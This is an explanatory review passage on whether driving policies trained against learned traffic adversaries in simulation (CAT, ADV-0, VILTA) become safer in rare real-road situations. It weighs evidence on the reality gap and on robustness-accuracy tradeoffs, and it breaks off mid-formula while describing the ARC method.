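# Does robustness to a learned adversary carry over to rare situations on real roads?

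## Learned adversaries, rare events and simulated driving

An automated vehicle drives using a policy, a program that turns what the vehicle observes into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a planned path. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022), a survey of driving simulators, defines a policy as the mapping from sensor inputs to actuator outputs. Developers train many policies in simulation, where crashes injure nobody. Some researchers also add a learned adversary, a trained model that controls other road users so as to lower the policy's score. Adversarial training improves the policy by having it practise on the scenarios the adversary produces. Researchers hope the policy will then cope better with rare dangers on real roads, but whether it does is hard to say because the training and most of the testing take place in simulation.

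In a cut-in, a car in the next lane moves into the gap just ahead. Most cut-ins are harmless, but when the gap is short, the driver behind has a second or two to brake. A driving policy can be tested on the same cut-in in a recording, in a simulator, with an adversary controlling the other car, or with physical cars, and success in each setting is evidence of something different.

### The cut-in in a recording and in a simulator

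Researchers can feed a recording of a drive to a policy and compare the policy's choices with the original driver's, but those choices don't change the next frame. In a closed loop, the policy's actions change what happens next. If it brakes late when a car cuts in, it ends up closer to that car and has to respond from there.

A closed-loop simulation needs a rule for moving the other cars. The simplest is log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the policy. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving policies this way in scenes rebuilt from real logs. Between 39 and 47% of episodes ended in a collision, and most of these collisions were not the policy's fault. Typically, the policy slowed down where the original driver had not, and the recorded car behind drove into it.

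The alternative is reactive traffic, in which other road users respond to what the policy does. In AETHER, each car keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, and then brakes. Switching to reactive traffic cut the collisions that were not the policy's fault from 195 to 9 across 656 paired episodes. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, which was not a statistically significant increase. Reactive traffic is the more sensible test of a policy that departs from the log, but Li and colleagues did not test whether their reactive cars behave as real drivers do, so the lower figure may not be the true one.

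### The cut-in under an adversary

*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how an adversary makes a cut-in worse. The method takes a nine-second scene recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company, and changes the path of one nearby car so that, for instance, it suddenly swerves into the lane of the policy's car.

It keeps the first second of the scene. A motion predictor trained on recorded driving then proposes 32 ways in which the other car might continue, each with a probability. This predictor is the traffic prior: a model of ordinary traffic that holds the adversary close to plausible behaviour. The method also stores the policy's last five drives through the same scene, and checks every proposed path against every stored drive for a collision. Path i receives the score

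score(i) = P(i) × Σⱼ Q(j) × C(i, j)

where P(i) is the predictor's probability for the path, Q(j) is the probability of the policy's stored drive j, and C(i, j) is zero if the two cars never touch and 0.99ᵏ if they first touch at time step k. The path with the highest score replaces the recorded one. The policy drives the altered scene and learns from the result, and the next round of selection works from its newer habits.

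Because of the multiplication, a path that guarantees a crash but has almost no chance of happening, according to the predictor, ranks below a fairly likely path that causes a crash most of the time. Even with this restraint, rewriting 100 test scenes raised one policy's crash rate from 14% in the recorded scenes to 69% in the rewritten ones.

CAT trains only the predictor and keeps the selection rule fixed. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, which also trains the generator of paths against the current policy, with a penalty on the generator's KL divergence from the prior (a measure, in nats, of how far one probability distribution departs from another). Both methods seek the policy π with the best score J against the worst traffic f in a set F of realistic traffic, written formally as max over π of min over f in F of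 J(π, f). If F includes traffic that never occurs on real roads, the resulting policy is of no practical use, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

Much of the research on adversarial attacks deals with perception rather than traffic. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) catalogues stickers, patches, shadows and lasers that fool traffic-sign recognition, along with attacks on LiDAR, the laser-based range sensor. An adversary of that kind would make the policy misperceive the cutting-in car, whereas CAT's adversary moves the car. The two are easy to confuse because both literatures use the term "physical attacks". Evidence about stickers is little guide to cut-ins. In what follows, an adversary acts on traffic unless the text says that it alters images.

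The other confusion is between testing with an adversary and training with one. An implausible scenario wastes some engineering time in testing, but in training it changes the policy, and that change may affect every later drive.

### The cut-in between physical cars

In *Video2Track*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used physical cars on a proving ground at Tongji University in Shanghai to re-enact a cut-in from a video of real driving. They measured how tight the cut-in was by the predicted gap between the two cars' arrival times at the point where their paths meet, which was 1.90 seconds in the video and 1.83 seconds on the track.

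Tian and colleagues then made the manoeuvre harder. A computer received the tested car's position live, predicted its response, and steered the other car to narrow the gap. Over five runs the smallest gap averaged 0.48 seconds, compared with 2.64 seconds when the other car followed a fixed script. So a reactive adversary can work with physical cars, but all of this took place on a closed track, and they used the adversary only to test a vehicle, not to train one. They also computed the adversary's moves by solving a game at each planning step instead of training it.

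Some tests combine real and simulated driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a Lincoln MKZ driving alone on the Mcity test track in Michigan while software inserted virtual cars into its camera images. The Lincoln physically braked when a virtual car cut in.

### Why dangerous cut-ins are scarce

Ordinary cut-ins are common on public roads, but difficult ones are rare. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) extracted 414,770 cut-ins from a single naturalistic driving programme at the University of Michigan. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's logs for challenging situations, including cars cutting aggressively across the lane. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers rejected about 70% of that, leaving roughly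 0.03% of the total. Even these situations are not necessarily dangerous, since the criteria also include detours around roadworks.

The "long tail" of driving usually means the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for much of the danger. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) complain that people use the phrase loosely. They argue that what matters is the combination of very rare safety-critical events and a vast number of variables, whether or not the distribution has a long tail in the technical sense. They call this combination the curse of rarity.

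The rarity of dangerous moments makes learning hard. A neural network improves by averaging, over a batch of data, the direction in which each example suggests changing its parameters. Suppose that dangerous moments make up a fraction p of the data, and that ordinary moments contribute nothing, on average, to what the network learns about danger but still add noise. Liu and Feng prove that, if the size of the learning signal does not depend on whether a moment is dangerous, the variance of the average over all the data is at least 1/p times what it would be if only the dangerous moments counted. (They call this growth exponential because they define rarity as the negative logarithm of p.) If p is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large, and with a thousand moments to a batch, about 999 batches in every 1,000 would contain no dangerous moment at all. Liu and Feng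 expect their assumption about the size of the signal to hold roughly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random, and less reliably afterwards.

Liu and Feng (2022), in an earlier preprint with nearly the same title, observe that a policy needs data from near misses, in which it avoided the crash, as well as from crashes. Collecting only crashes would not fix the problem, because the training data would contain penalties but no examples of the driving that earns a reward.

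Rarity also makes safety hard to measure. By the preprint's estimate, human drivers have a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles, so checking that a policy is as safe as a person would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The problem gets worse as policies become safer, because they produce fewer of the events needed for learning and measurement.

A learned adversary is attractive because it can generate thousands of dangerous cut-ins. The drawback is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. A policy trained among cars that keep swerving at it may learn to brake hard for any car that drifts towards the lane line. That would harm its ordinary performance, which is how well it drives in common, undisturbed situations, and on a motorway it might well create a new risk of being hit from behind.

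### The reality gap and three steps of transfer

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, distinguishes two errors that this gap can cause. False confidence arises when the simulator is easier than the road and so fails to expose real failures. For example, if simulated brakes always grip as they would on a dry road, a policy may survive a half-second cut-in in simulation but hit the car in real rain. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not reproduce in reality. The rear-end collisions under log replay are probably false alarms, since a real driver behind a slowing car would usually brake.

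A policy trained against a learned adversary in simulation can come to rely on grip that real tyres lack, and it can use up training time on crashes that would not happen on a real road.

It follows that "the policy became more robust" could mean at least three things, and research papers often run them together.

- **From one adversary to another.** The policy trained against one adversary, and it also does better against an adversary that it never met, in the same simulator.
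- **From generated to recorded rare events.** The policy also does better on dangerous or unusual scenes that researchers picked out of real driving logs and played back in a simulator.
- **From the simulator to the road.** The policy also does better in a physical vehicle, among people who are not following anyone's model.

Success at one of these steps does not imply success at the next. CAT's adversary, for example, controls only vehicles, so a policy might learn to handle every car that any such adversary sends across its path and still fail on a recorded scene with a mattress in the lane. A policy that also handles the recorded scenes might still fail on the road, because only the movements of the other road users are real in those scenes. The simulator generates the policy's braking, its sensor readings and any reactions to it. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the general point that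 robustness is stability under changes and does not itself establish correspondence with reality.

Failing at one step also does not mean a policy will fail at the next. For example, a policy could lose to a second adversary whose manoeuvres no human driver would attempt and still be safer on the road.

Little published evidence connects robustness to a learned adversary with rare situations on real roads. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* usefully reports separate tests against unseen adversaries and on recorded rare events, but all of them were run in one simulator, MetaDrive. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated CAT in simulation alone, and claim only that the results show promise for real-world driving.

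Optimists think that robustness to a learned adversary carries over to real roads, because an adversary that stays close to real traffic produces the kinds of danger that real traffic contains. Sceptics reply that the driving policy mostly adapts to one opponent in one simulator, and that the gains fade when either changes. Others think that searching for the worst case is a mistake, and that training scenarios should be realistic and solvable, meaning that some feasible way of driving avoids the crash.

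## The view that robustness to a learned adversary carries over

Optimists expect a policy that avoids a crash when a car cuts in half a second ahead to handle a two-second cut-in easily. Real drivers are mostly trying not to hit anyone, so even their worst driving should be less dangerous than an adversary's deliberate attacks. A policy that withstands the worst that plausible traffic can do should therefore also withstand real traffic, including its rare dangers.

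The other half of the argument is that an adversary saves time. It can produce a dangerous situation whenever training needs one, while a fleet has to wait for one to occur, and only about 0.03% of the miles in Waymo's logs held a challenging situation. *ADV-0* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained each policy for a million time steps at ten steps per simulated second. Each run therefore covered about 28 hours of driving, and it took just under six hours on two graphics cards. A car driven for 28 hours on public roads might not meet any dangerous situations.

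Optimists also want the adversary to keep learning, because a policy can memorise a fixed set of hard scenes and then gain little from practising on them. An adversary that trains alongside the policy can target whatever the policy still gets wrong.

### From pendulums to traffic

The method comes from robotics. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small neural networks against each other in a physics simulator. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. One network controlled a simulated body, such as a pole balanced on a cart or a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, and the other, the adversary, pushed it. The pole's adversary applied a force to the centre of the pole. The half-cheetah's adversary chose six numbers at each step, which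 set the forces on the torso and both feet.

According to a survey, *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the adversary earned its reward by driving the body into the sequences of states where the first network scored worst, to prepare that network for differences between training and testing conditions. This makes sense for a walking robot, because a foot that slips on an unexpectedly smooth floor moves much as if something had pushed it. A network that has learned to recover from pushes has therefore had some practice at recovering from slips, even if nobody modelled the smooth floor.

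Realistic attacks are harder to produce in traffic than on a pendulum. Any push on a pendulum is physically possible, but no driver would take most of the paths that a program could draw for a car. The search is also much larger, since the adversary must produce a whole path rather than a handful of forces. Nie and colleagues tried using ordinary reinforcement learning to train an adversary from scratch to produce paths in recorded traffic, but in their preliminary experiments training did not converge. CAT and ADV-0 both avoid this problem by starting from a traffic prior.

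### The max-min objective

CAT and ADV-0 inherit their max-min objective from the work on pendulums and runners. With the score J written out in full, it is:

max over π of min over f in F of J(π, f), where J(π, f) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In the formula, sₜ is the situation at time step t, including the road, the speed of the policy's car and the surrounding cars. The action aₜ is the policy's response, such as braking, and R is the reward for that step. The factor γ, which ADV-0 sets to 0.99, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward at the end of a nine-second scene counts about 40% as much as the same reward at the start. (CAT leaves γ out.) Σ adds up the rewards over the steps until the scene ends, and E averages over chance. The result, J, is the policy's average total score, called the return.

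The "min" selects the traffic f in the realistic set F under which the policy π scores worst, and the "max" selects the policy whose worst score is highest.

This makes the optimists' comparison precise. If a policy scores at least 40 against the worst traffic in F, it scores at least 40 against all the traffic in F, because the rest is no worse. If real traffic belongs to F, the guarantee covers it, and nobody needs to know in advance what it will be like.

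The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion holds only if F contains the real traffic and the search found the true minimum. Even then, a good worst case does not mean that the policy will drive better in ordinary traffic than one trained without an adversary. A policy that drives at walking pace, for example, might have an excellent worst case but be dangerous on a motorway. Supporters of this view therefore need experimental evidence as well.

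### CAT and its effect on recorded scenes

CAT uses Bayes' rule to score each candidate path. In effect, Zhang and colleagues assume that a crash happens in the scene and look for the path of the other car that most probably led to it. They predict the policy's response from its own recent drives rather than from a model of human drivers, because a half-trained policy does not drive like a person.

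CAT is also fast enough to use during training. It takes about 3.3 seconds to produce an adversarial scene, compared with about 153 seconds for STRIVE, an earlier method that improves a path gradually. At those speeds, 10,000 scenes would take CAT about nine hours and STRIVE nearly 18 days.

Zhang and colleagues split 500 recorded Waymo scenes into 400 for training and 100 for testing, and trained the same kind of policy in four ways. The first policy trained on the unmodified scenes, the second against attacks that followed hand-written rules, the third against adversarial paths computed once before training, and the fourth with CAT, which recomputes the paths as the policy changes.

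| Training traffic | Crashes in recorded test scenes | Crashes in test scenes rewritten by CAT | Route completed in recorded test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Hand-written attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks computed once | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

The first column of results is the best evidence here for the optimists. The recorded test scenes contain no adversary, yet the policy trained with CAT crashed about a third less often in them than the policy trained only on recorded traffic. It also completed about as much of its route, so it did not avoid crashes by driving slowly. The policy trained against hand-written attacks did, and it completed about ten percentage points less of its route. Attacks computed once helped less than attacks adapted to the policy as it trained, as the optimists would expect.

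There are two reasons for caution. The recorded scenes use log replay, so some of the crashes may not be the policy's fault. More importantly, a policy that crashes in 13% of nine-second scenes is far from ready for real roads. Adversarial training improved this weak policy, but we don't yet know whether it would improve a good one as much.

### ADV-0 step by step

ADV-0 keeps much of CAT's setup, including the motion predictor, the 32 candidate paths and the five stored drives. It changes the adversary's objective and lets the path generator learn.

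The program starts with a recorded scene. It samples 32 candidate paths for one nearby car, using a generator that begins as a copy of the traffic prior.

Next it estimates the policy's return against each candidate. Simulating all 32 would be slow, so the program lays each candidate path over the policy's last five drives through the same scene, works out what the policy would have scored, and averages the results. If there are no stored drives, the policy first drives the scene once as recorded. But a stored drive can't react to a new path, so Nie and colleagues checked the estimates against 12,800 full simulations in which the policy did react. The estimates ranked the most damaging of the 32 candidates first 61% of the time and in the top four 84% of the time. That seems good enough for choosing training scenes, but not for claiming to have found the true worst case.

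The program then reweights the candidates. In the theory behind ADV-0, a path Y should have the probability

P(Y) × exp(−J(π, Y)/τ) / Z

where P(Y) is its probability under the traffic prior, J(π, Y) is the policy's return against it, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature, τ, sets how strongly the adversary favours paths that hurt the policy. The formula is the exact solution to a trade-off: the adversary makes the policy's average return as low as it can, but pays a penalty of τ for each nat of KL divergence from the prior.

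Reweighting can only choose among the paths that the generator produces. As the policy improves, the paths that still make it fail become less and less probable under the prior. If such a path has a probability of one in 1,000, a set of 32 independent samples will include it only about 3% of the time. ADV-0 therefore updates the generator too, using pairs of paths from the same scene. In each pair, it labels the path with the lower estimated return for the policy as preferred. It keeps the pair only if the two returns differ by more than five points and the paths lie more than two metres apart, which removes pairs that are too similar to rank reliably. It then trains the generator to make the preferred path more probable and the other less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the prior.

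Nie and colleagues adapted this technique from language models, where developers use it to train on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. ADV-0 uses the estimated return instead of human judgements. Comparing pairs also avoids the need to compute Z, which would mean adding up the weights of every possible path. Z is the same for both members of a pair, so it cancels out.

The policy trains while the generator stays fixed. The program samples new candidates, picks one at random with a higher chance for those with low returns, and puts it into the scene. The policy drives and learns from its reward, and the program stores the drive with the earlier ones. After every five policy updates, the program trains the generator again.

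Nie and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this contest settles into an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The proof assumes exact updates on both sides, but the working program uses 32 candidates and an approximate return. The proof therefore explains the design but does not guarantee that a given training run reaches the equilibrium.

### The reweighting by hand

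Suppose the other car has only three candidate paths. It can stay in its lane, cut in with room to spare, or cut in so tightly that the policy's car hits it. The table gives each path's prior probability, the policy's return against it, and the share of training scenes in which it would appear at two temperatures.

| Path of the other car | Prior probability | Policy's return | Share at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 0.1 |
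|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 0.90 | 1.0 | 87% | 1% |
| Cuts in with room | 0.09 | 0.8 | 11% | 1% |
| Cuts in and causes a crash | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2% | 98% |

At temperature 1, the weight of the crash is 0.01 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.009. The weight of staying in lane is 0.90 × exp(−1), or about 0.331. The three weights add up to 0.381, so the crash's share is 0.009/0.381, or about 2%. At temperature 0.1, the exponents are ten times as large. The weight of the crash falls to 0.01 × exp(−1), or about 0.0037, and the weight of staying in lane falls to 0.90 × exp(−10), or about 0.00004.

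In 1,000 scenes drawn from the prior, the crash would come up about ten times, compared with 24 times at temperature 1 and about 981 times at temperature 0.1. This changes how strongly training rewards avoiding the crash. Under the prior, avoiding it completely would raise the policy's average return by only 0.009, a gain that driving a little less smoothly the rest of the time could easily cancel. At temperature 0.1, avoiding it completely would raise the average return by 0.88.

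Once the policy learns to handle one situation, the adversary shifts toward others where the policy scores lower, without an engineer having to notice that the first problem was solved. Suppose the policy's return on the tight cut-in rises from 0.1 to 0.9. At temperature 0.1, the share of that path falls from 98% to about 2%, and the share of the roomier cut-in, where the policy now scores lowest, rises from 1% to about 42%.

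A lower temperature gives more practice with the crash but makes the training traffic less like real traffic. At temperature 1 the reweighted distribution is less than 0.01 nats from the prior, and at 0.1 it is about 4.4 nats away.

Nie and colleagues tried a range of temperatures and found that 0.1 worked best and both extremes gave worse policies. At the low extreme, close to zero, the adversary always chose the candidate path that looked most damaging, which they think overwhelmed the policy early in training, before it had learned anything general. At a temperature of 5, the adversary hardly distinguished between harmful and harmless paths, so training became little more than practice on random variations in traffic.

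That figure does not apply directly to the toy example, because the effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the returns. Returns in the example lie between 0 and 1, while those in the driving tests were often 40 or 50. With returns that large and no rescaling, the most damaging candidate would be picked almost every time at a temperature of 0.1.

The working program also departs from the theory when it picks a training scene. It weights the candidates by exp(−J/τ) alone and leaves out the prior probability, because the candidates are already samples from the generator. This is reasonable if likely paths appear more often among the 32. But if each of the three paths in the example appeared once, the crash would get 53% of the scenes at temperature 1 instead of 2%. The generator's settings include a filter for paths that are too close together, so likely paths may not appear much more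 often than unlikely ones. The policy may therefore train on more extreme traffic than the formula suggests.

### Why the adversary attacks the whole return

CAT's adversary is designed only to cause collisions. Nie and colleagues object that the policy's objective includes more than avoiding them. In their experiments, the policy earns reward for progress along the route, speed and arrival, and loses ten points for crashing or leaving the road. An adversary that counts only crashes isn't designed to force the policy off the road or trap it at a junction, so the policy may become good at avoiding one type of crash and stay weak everywhere else.

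The comparison of selection rules supports this. When the program chose paths for their collision risk alone, the policy crashed in 57% of scenes and failed in some other way in 8%. When the program chose them by estimated return, crashes fell to 51%, but other failures rose to 21% and the policy's average return was lower. Policies trained against the collision-only adversary also crashed in slightly more test scenes (27%) than those trained against the return-based one (24%).

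However, an adversary that minimises the whole return may cause a delay rather than a crash, even though most passengers would consider the crash worse. Suppose the reward is one point per metre of progress, with a ten-point penalty for crashing, and leave aside the bonus for speed. A policy that drives 50 metres and then crashes scores 50 − 10 = 40, but one that gets stuck behind another car after 10 metres scores 10. Attacking the whole return is only as sensible as the reward itself, so a developer who cares mainly about rare crashes would want to make the crash penalty much larger than ten points.

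### VILTA and the language model as adversary

CAT and ADV-0 both start from a predictor trained on recorded traffic, which may never generate anything very new. In *VILTA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to address this with a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, without further training, to edit the path of a nearby car while they trained a driving policy in the CARLA simulator.

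A simple rule first selects the closest car within a danger zone and assigns it a manoeuvre, such as braking suddenly if it is ahead in the same lane or cutting in if it is in the next lane. A second rule draws an ordinary path for that car by blending its current motion with the route on the map. Gemini receives a top-down view of the scene, assesses whether the manoeuvre suits it, and edits the path to make it more dangerous. The program then smooths the path and passes it through a controller that limits the car to movements a real vehicle could make.

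Chen and colleagues found that edited paths came closer to the policy's car than ordinary ones and involved harder acceleration and steering. Paths that Gemini wrote from scratch were varied but came no closer than the ordinary ones.

The policies were trained in one simulated town and tested in three, including the training town. Averaged over the towns, the policy trained with VILTA crashed in 34% of the challenging scenarios, compared with 57% for a policy trained with CAT. In normal traffic the figures were 21% and 29%. The first comparison is less impressive than it looks, because VILTA's own editor produced the challenging scenarios and only the VILTA policy had trained against that editor. The result in normal traffic is better evidence that robustness carries over, but it is mixed, because the VILTA policy had about three times as many collisions per kilometre there as the CAT policy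 and hit things at higher speed. Each figure rests on three training runs.

The results are clearer on how often the adversary should appear. With one challenging scenario for every two normal ones, the policy crashed in 50% of the challenging tests in the training town. With one for every four, the rate fell to 27%, and it stayed at about 30% when challenging scenarios were rarer still. Chen and colleagues judged one in eight to be the best compromise. Like the results on temperature, this suggests that training against the worst traffic as much as possible, which is the simplest version of the optimists' advice, is wrong even by the optimists' own measures.

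VILTA also fits the max-min objective only loosely. Gemini does not receive the policy's return or learn from the policy's failures, so nothing in the method searches for the worst case. VILTA does support the optimists' view by generating dangerous situations that do not depend on one set of recordings. The range of these situations is still limited, because fixed rules choose the car and the manoeuvre, and only one car attacks at a time.

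### What the optimists claim about the road

All three driving methods have been tested only in simulation, and their developers differ in how confident they are about real roads. Chen and colleagues are the most cautious, listing the lack of real-world testing as a limitation and leaving it to future work. Zhang and colleagues go a little further and hope their method will work on real roads because their test scenes came from real traffic.

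Nie and colleagues make the boldest claim, that ADV-0 raises a certified lower bound on real-world performance. The bound assumes that the traffic prior closely approximates real traffic, and they say it covers events that are rare but plausible under that prior, not anomalies outside it. They acknowledge in their appendix that the "real-world" rare events in their tests are recorded scenes in the simulator.

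The proof also assumes that traffic is the only difference between the simulator and the road, so the same steering and braking always lead to the same result once the other cars' paths are given. The bound therefore doesn't cover the rest of the reality gap, such as the poorer grip of tyres in real rain.

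## The view that it does not carry over

Sceptics point out that a policy can raise its score against an adversary without becoming a better driver. It can learn that adversary's patterns, adapt to traffic that could not exist, or keep so far back that nothing can cut in on it. Sceptics also argue that even real robustness may do more harm in ordinary driving than it prevents in emergencies. The evidence for some of these arguments is much better than for others.

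### Learning one opponent's habits

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate the problem with a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. Judging by its score, it seems able to handle wind. But if the wind stops, the robot will still be leaning and may fall over, and a wind from the south would be worse.

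Adding randomness to the adversary may not help. These adversaries usually draw each push from a bell curve. If the curve is narrow, the robot can predict the push, and if it is wide, the pushes roughly cancel out over time. Either way, the robot doesn't learn that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

The robot has found a good reply to one adversary, which is not the same as finding the policy with the best worst case, the goal of the max-min objective. Vinitsky and colleagues note that this objective may have no stable solution in which each side uses a single fixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any fixed choice loses to some other choice.

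Vinitsky and colleagues tested adversarial training on three simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, the half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant". The adversary added its own signal to the motor commands, at up to a quarter of the policy's maximum. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against three adversaries, with one picked at random for each episode, still did well against adversaries from other runs.

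They also changed the friction of individual body parts, which no adversary had controlled. In these tests the hopper's average reward was 472 after training without an adversary, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. In another set of tests, which varied friction and body mass together, training with one adversary gave a slightly lower reward than training with none (1,094 against 1,182). A single adversary can therefore help, but not reliably.

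CAT and ADV-0 are less exposed to this problem than the walking robot because their attacks change as the policy improves. But each still relies on one motion predictor, and a policy could learn the patterns in that predictor's output.

### Exploiting the simulator's errors

An adversary searches for anything that lowers the policy's score, including moves that are possible only in a simulator. A method can insert a path into a scene without driving a car along it, so a real car may be unable to follow that path.

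In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) report that aggressive searches for collisions can produce cars that spin on the spot or make impossibly sharp turns to reach their target. They train their own generator, SAGE, to rank any path that stays on the road and avoids other traffic above any path that does not. Among the acceptable paths, it balances danger against realism. When they removed the rule about staying on the road, the generator learned to take shortcuts off it, and its penalty for crossing road lines rose from about 1.1 to 11.7.

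CAT's penalty on the same measure was about 9.1. In 95% of scenes, its attacks hit a car that replayed its recorded path, compared with 76% for SAGE at its most aggressive. Some of CAT's extra success may therefore come from moves that real drivers rarely make.

But the comparison favours SAGE, because its developers trained it to obey the same kind of rules that they used to score it. A path can obey all such rules and still be unlike real driving. SAGE did slightly worse than CAT (8.1 against 7.2) on a measure that was not part of its training, the distance between its cars' speeds and those in recorded traffic.

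Engineers can correct these errors when they notice them, as SAGE does with its map rule and VILTA does with its limits on movement. But the adversary will keep searching for the errors they miss, and it is likely to find them faster than ordinary training would.

### A robot that became safer and less useful

Work on a physical robot gives some support to the claim that robustness reduces ordinary performance. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a four-wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One neural network used camera images of the person's gestures to switch the following on or off. Another converted a LiDAR scan of 541 distances into one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "forward".

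Their adversary altered the sensor readings and left the surroundings alone. For the camera network, it changed each colour value by at most ε steps on a scale of 256, which is too little for a person to notice at the strengths they used. Training then minimised the average worst-case error:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖μ‖ ≤ ε of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + μ))

Here xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ is its correct label, μ is the alteration, f is the network with parameters θ, and L measures the error. This is the max-min objective with the signs reversed, because it uses errors instead of rewards. In practice, a fast method estimated the worst alteration in a single step.

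Lechner and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the LiDAR network would never drive the robot forward into a nearby object. They used interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's outputs over a range of inputs. At safety level 1, an object counted as an obstacle if three neighbouring LiDAR rays measured less than 20 centimetres. At level 2, one ray was enough. Level 3 also extended the guarantee to scenes where the other rays measured up to four metres instead of three.

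They then put the physical robot through seven scenarios with each version of the network.

| Training of the LiDAR network | Accuracy on held-out scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The camera network misread gestures twice across its seven scenarios after standard training, twice after training with ε = 1, and 18 times with ε = 2.

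Lechner and colleagues found a scan for which the standard LiDAR network chose "forward" with a large object ten centimetres ahead. The safer networks could not make that mistake, but they failed to get through a narrow hallway or around some boxes. At levels 1 and 2, every failure happened while the robot was moving forward, close to the situations that the safety rule covered. This is the part of the result most relevant to cars, because a policy trained against cut-ins might also fail in situations that only resemble a cut-in.

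Lechner and colleagues also prove that a network trained this way has at least as much error, on average, outside the protected situations as inside them. The proof assumes that the network's average training error is no smaller than the worst error allowed inside them, and the result follows largely from this assumption. The robot trials are better evidence because the theorem compares the same network inside and outside the protected situations, not a protected network with an ordinary one.

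### The follow-up with 456 models

A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, asked whether newer methods had removed the cost. They trained 456 models on three tasks and tried five improvements:

- larger networks
- vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches
- smoother activation functions, the simple formulas inside a network's units
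- more careful training settings, mainly a stronger penalty on large parameters
- adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's parameters during training as well as its inputs.

The first task was driving in a simulator called VISTA. Each network had learned from a human driver's summer and winter trips to predict the road's curvature from a camera image. At each attack strength, Lechner and colleagues ran each model 100 times in each of four conditions (summer, winter, autumn and night), and counted a crash whenever the car left the road. Most models with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. None of the models trained on the stronger attacks could drive safely.

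No adversarially trained model could cope with autumn and night, which were absent from the training data. This counts against the view that robustness carries over, because training against worst-case small changes to an image made the networks worse at handling a large natural change.

The other two tasks used data from the 2021 robot but did not test the robot again. On 459 new gesture images, ResNet50, a standard image network, scored 93.5% after ordinary training. Adversarial training with ε = 4 cut this to 68.6%, while accuracy under attack rose from 2.3% to 77.0%. In the LiDAR task, Lechner and colleagues estimated from the earlier trials that a real robot needed at least 80% accuracy, and no network with a safety guarantee reached that level. Making the networks larger raised accuracy by a few percentage points, but the guarantee lowered it by several times that amount.

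The paper's best-known conclusion is that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. Taken literally, this does not fit the ResNet50 figures, where ordinary accuracy fell by 25 points and robustness rose by 75. Elsewhere in the paper, Lechner and colleagues compare the loss with the mostly single-digit improvements from the five newer methods. That comparison is more defensible, and it means that the newer methods had recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

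Even then, the largest vision transformer, with 304 million parameters, was an exception. After training with weight perturbation and ε = 8, its ordinary accuracy rose from 85.9% to 88.9%, and its accuracy under attack rose from 20.8% to 89.7%. A much smaller transformer with standard training still had the best ordinary accuracy, at 94.1%.

These results are four and five years old, and the driving networks had fewer than eight million parameters. Lechner and colleagues thought that larger models and better training might eventually close the gap. Their papers are good evidence that a tradeoff existed in 2021 and 2022, but not that it must exist for every system.

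### Keeping ordinary performance with a distillation loss

Optimists can also reply that these two studies altered sensor readings, not traffic. Changing a few pixels leaves the correct answer the same, so training teaches the network to ignore small differences in the image, some of which may be useful. When another car cuts in, the correct answer changes, and the policy learns to respond. The losses that Lechner and colleagues measured may therefore not occur with a traffic adversary.

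Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) provide some evidence for this view in *ARC* (Adversarially Robust Control). They began with a small network that had learned to follow another car on a motorway by copying a simulated expert. The network received its car's speed, its speed relative to the car ahead, and the gap in seconds, and it controlled the accelerator and brake. The adversary drove the car ahead and earned more reward as the gap shrank.

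The policy learned by minimising

−L_A + λ × |a − a₀|

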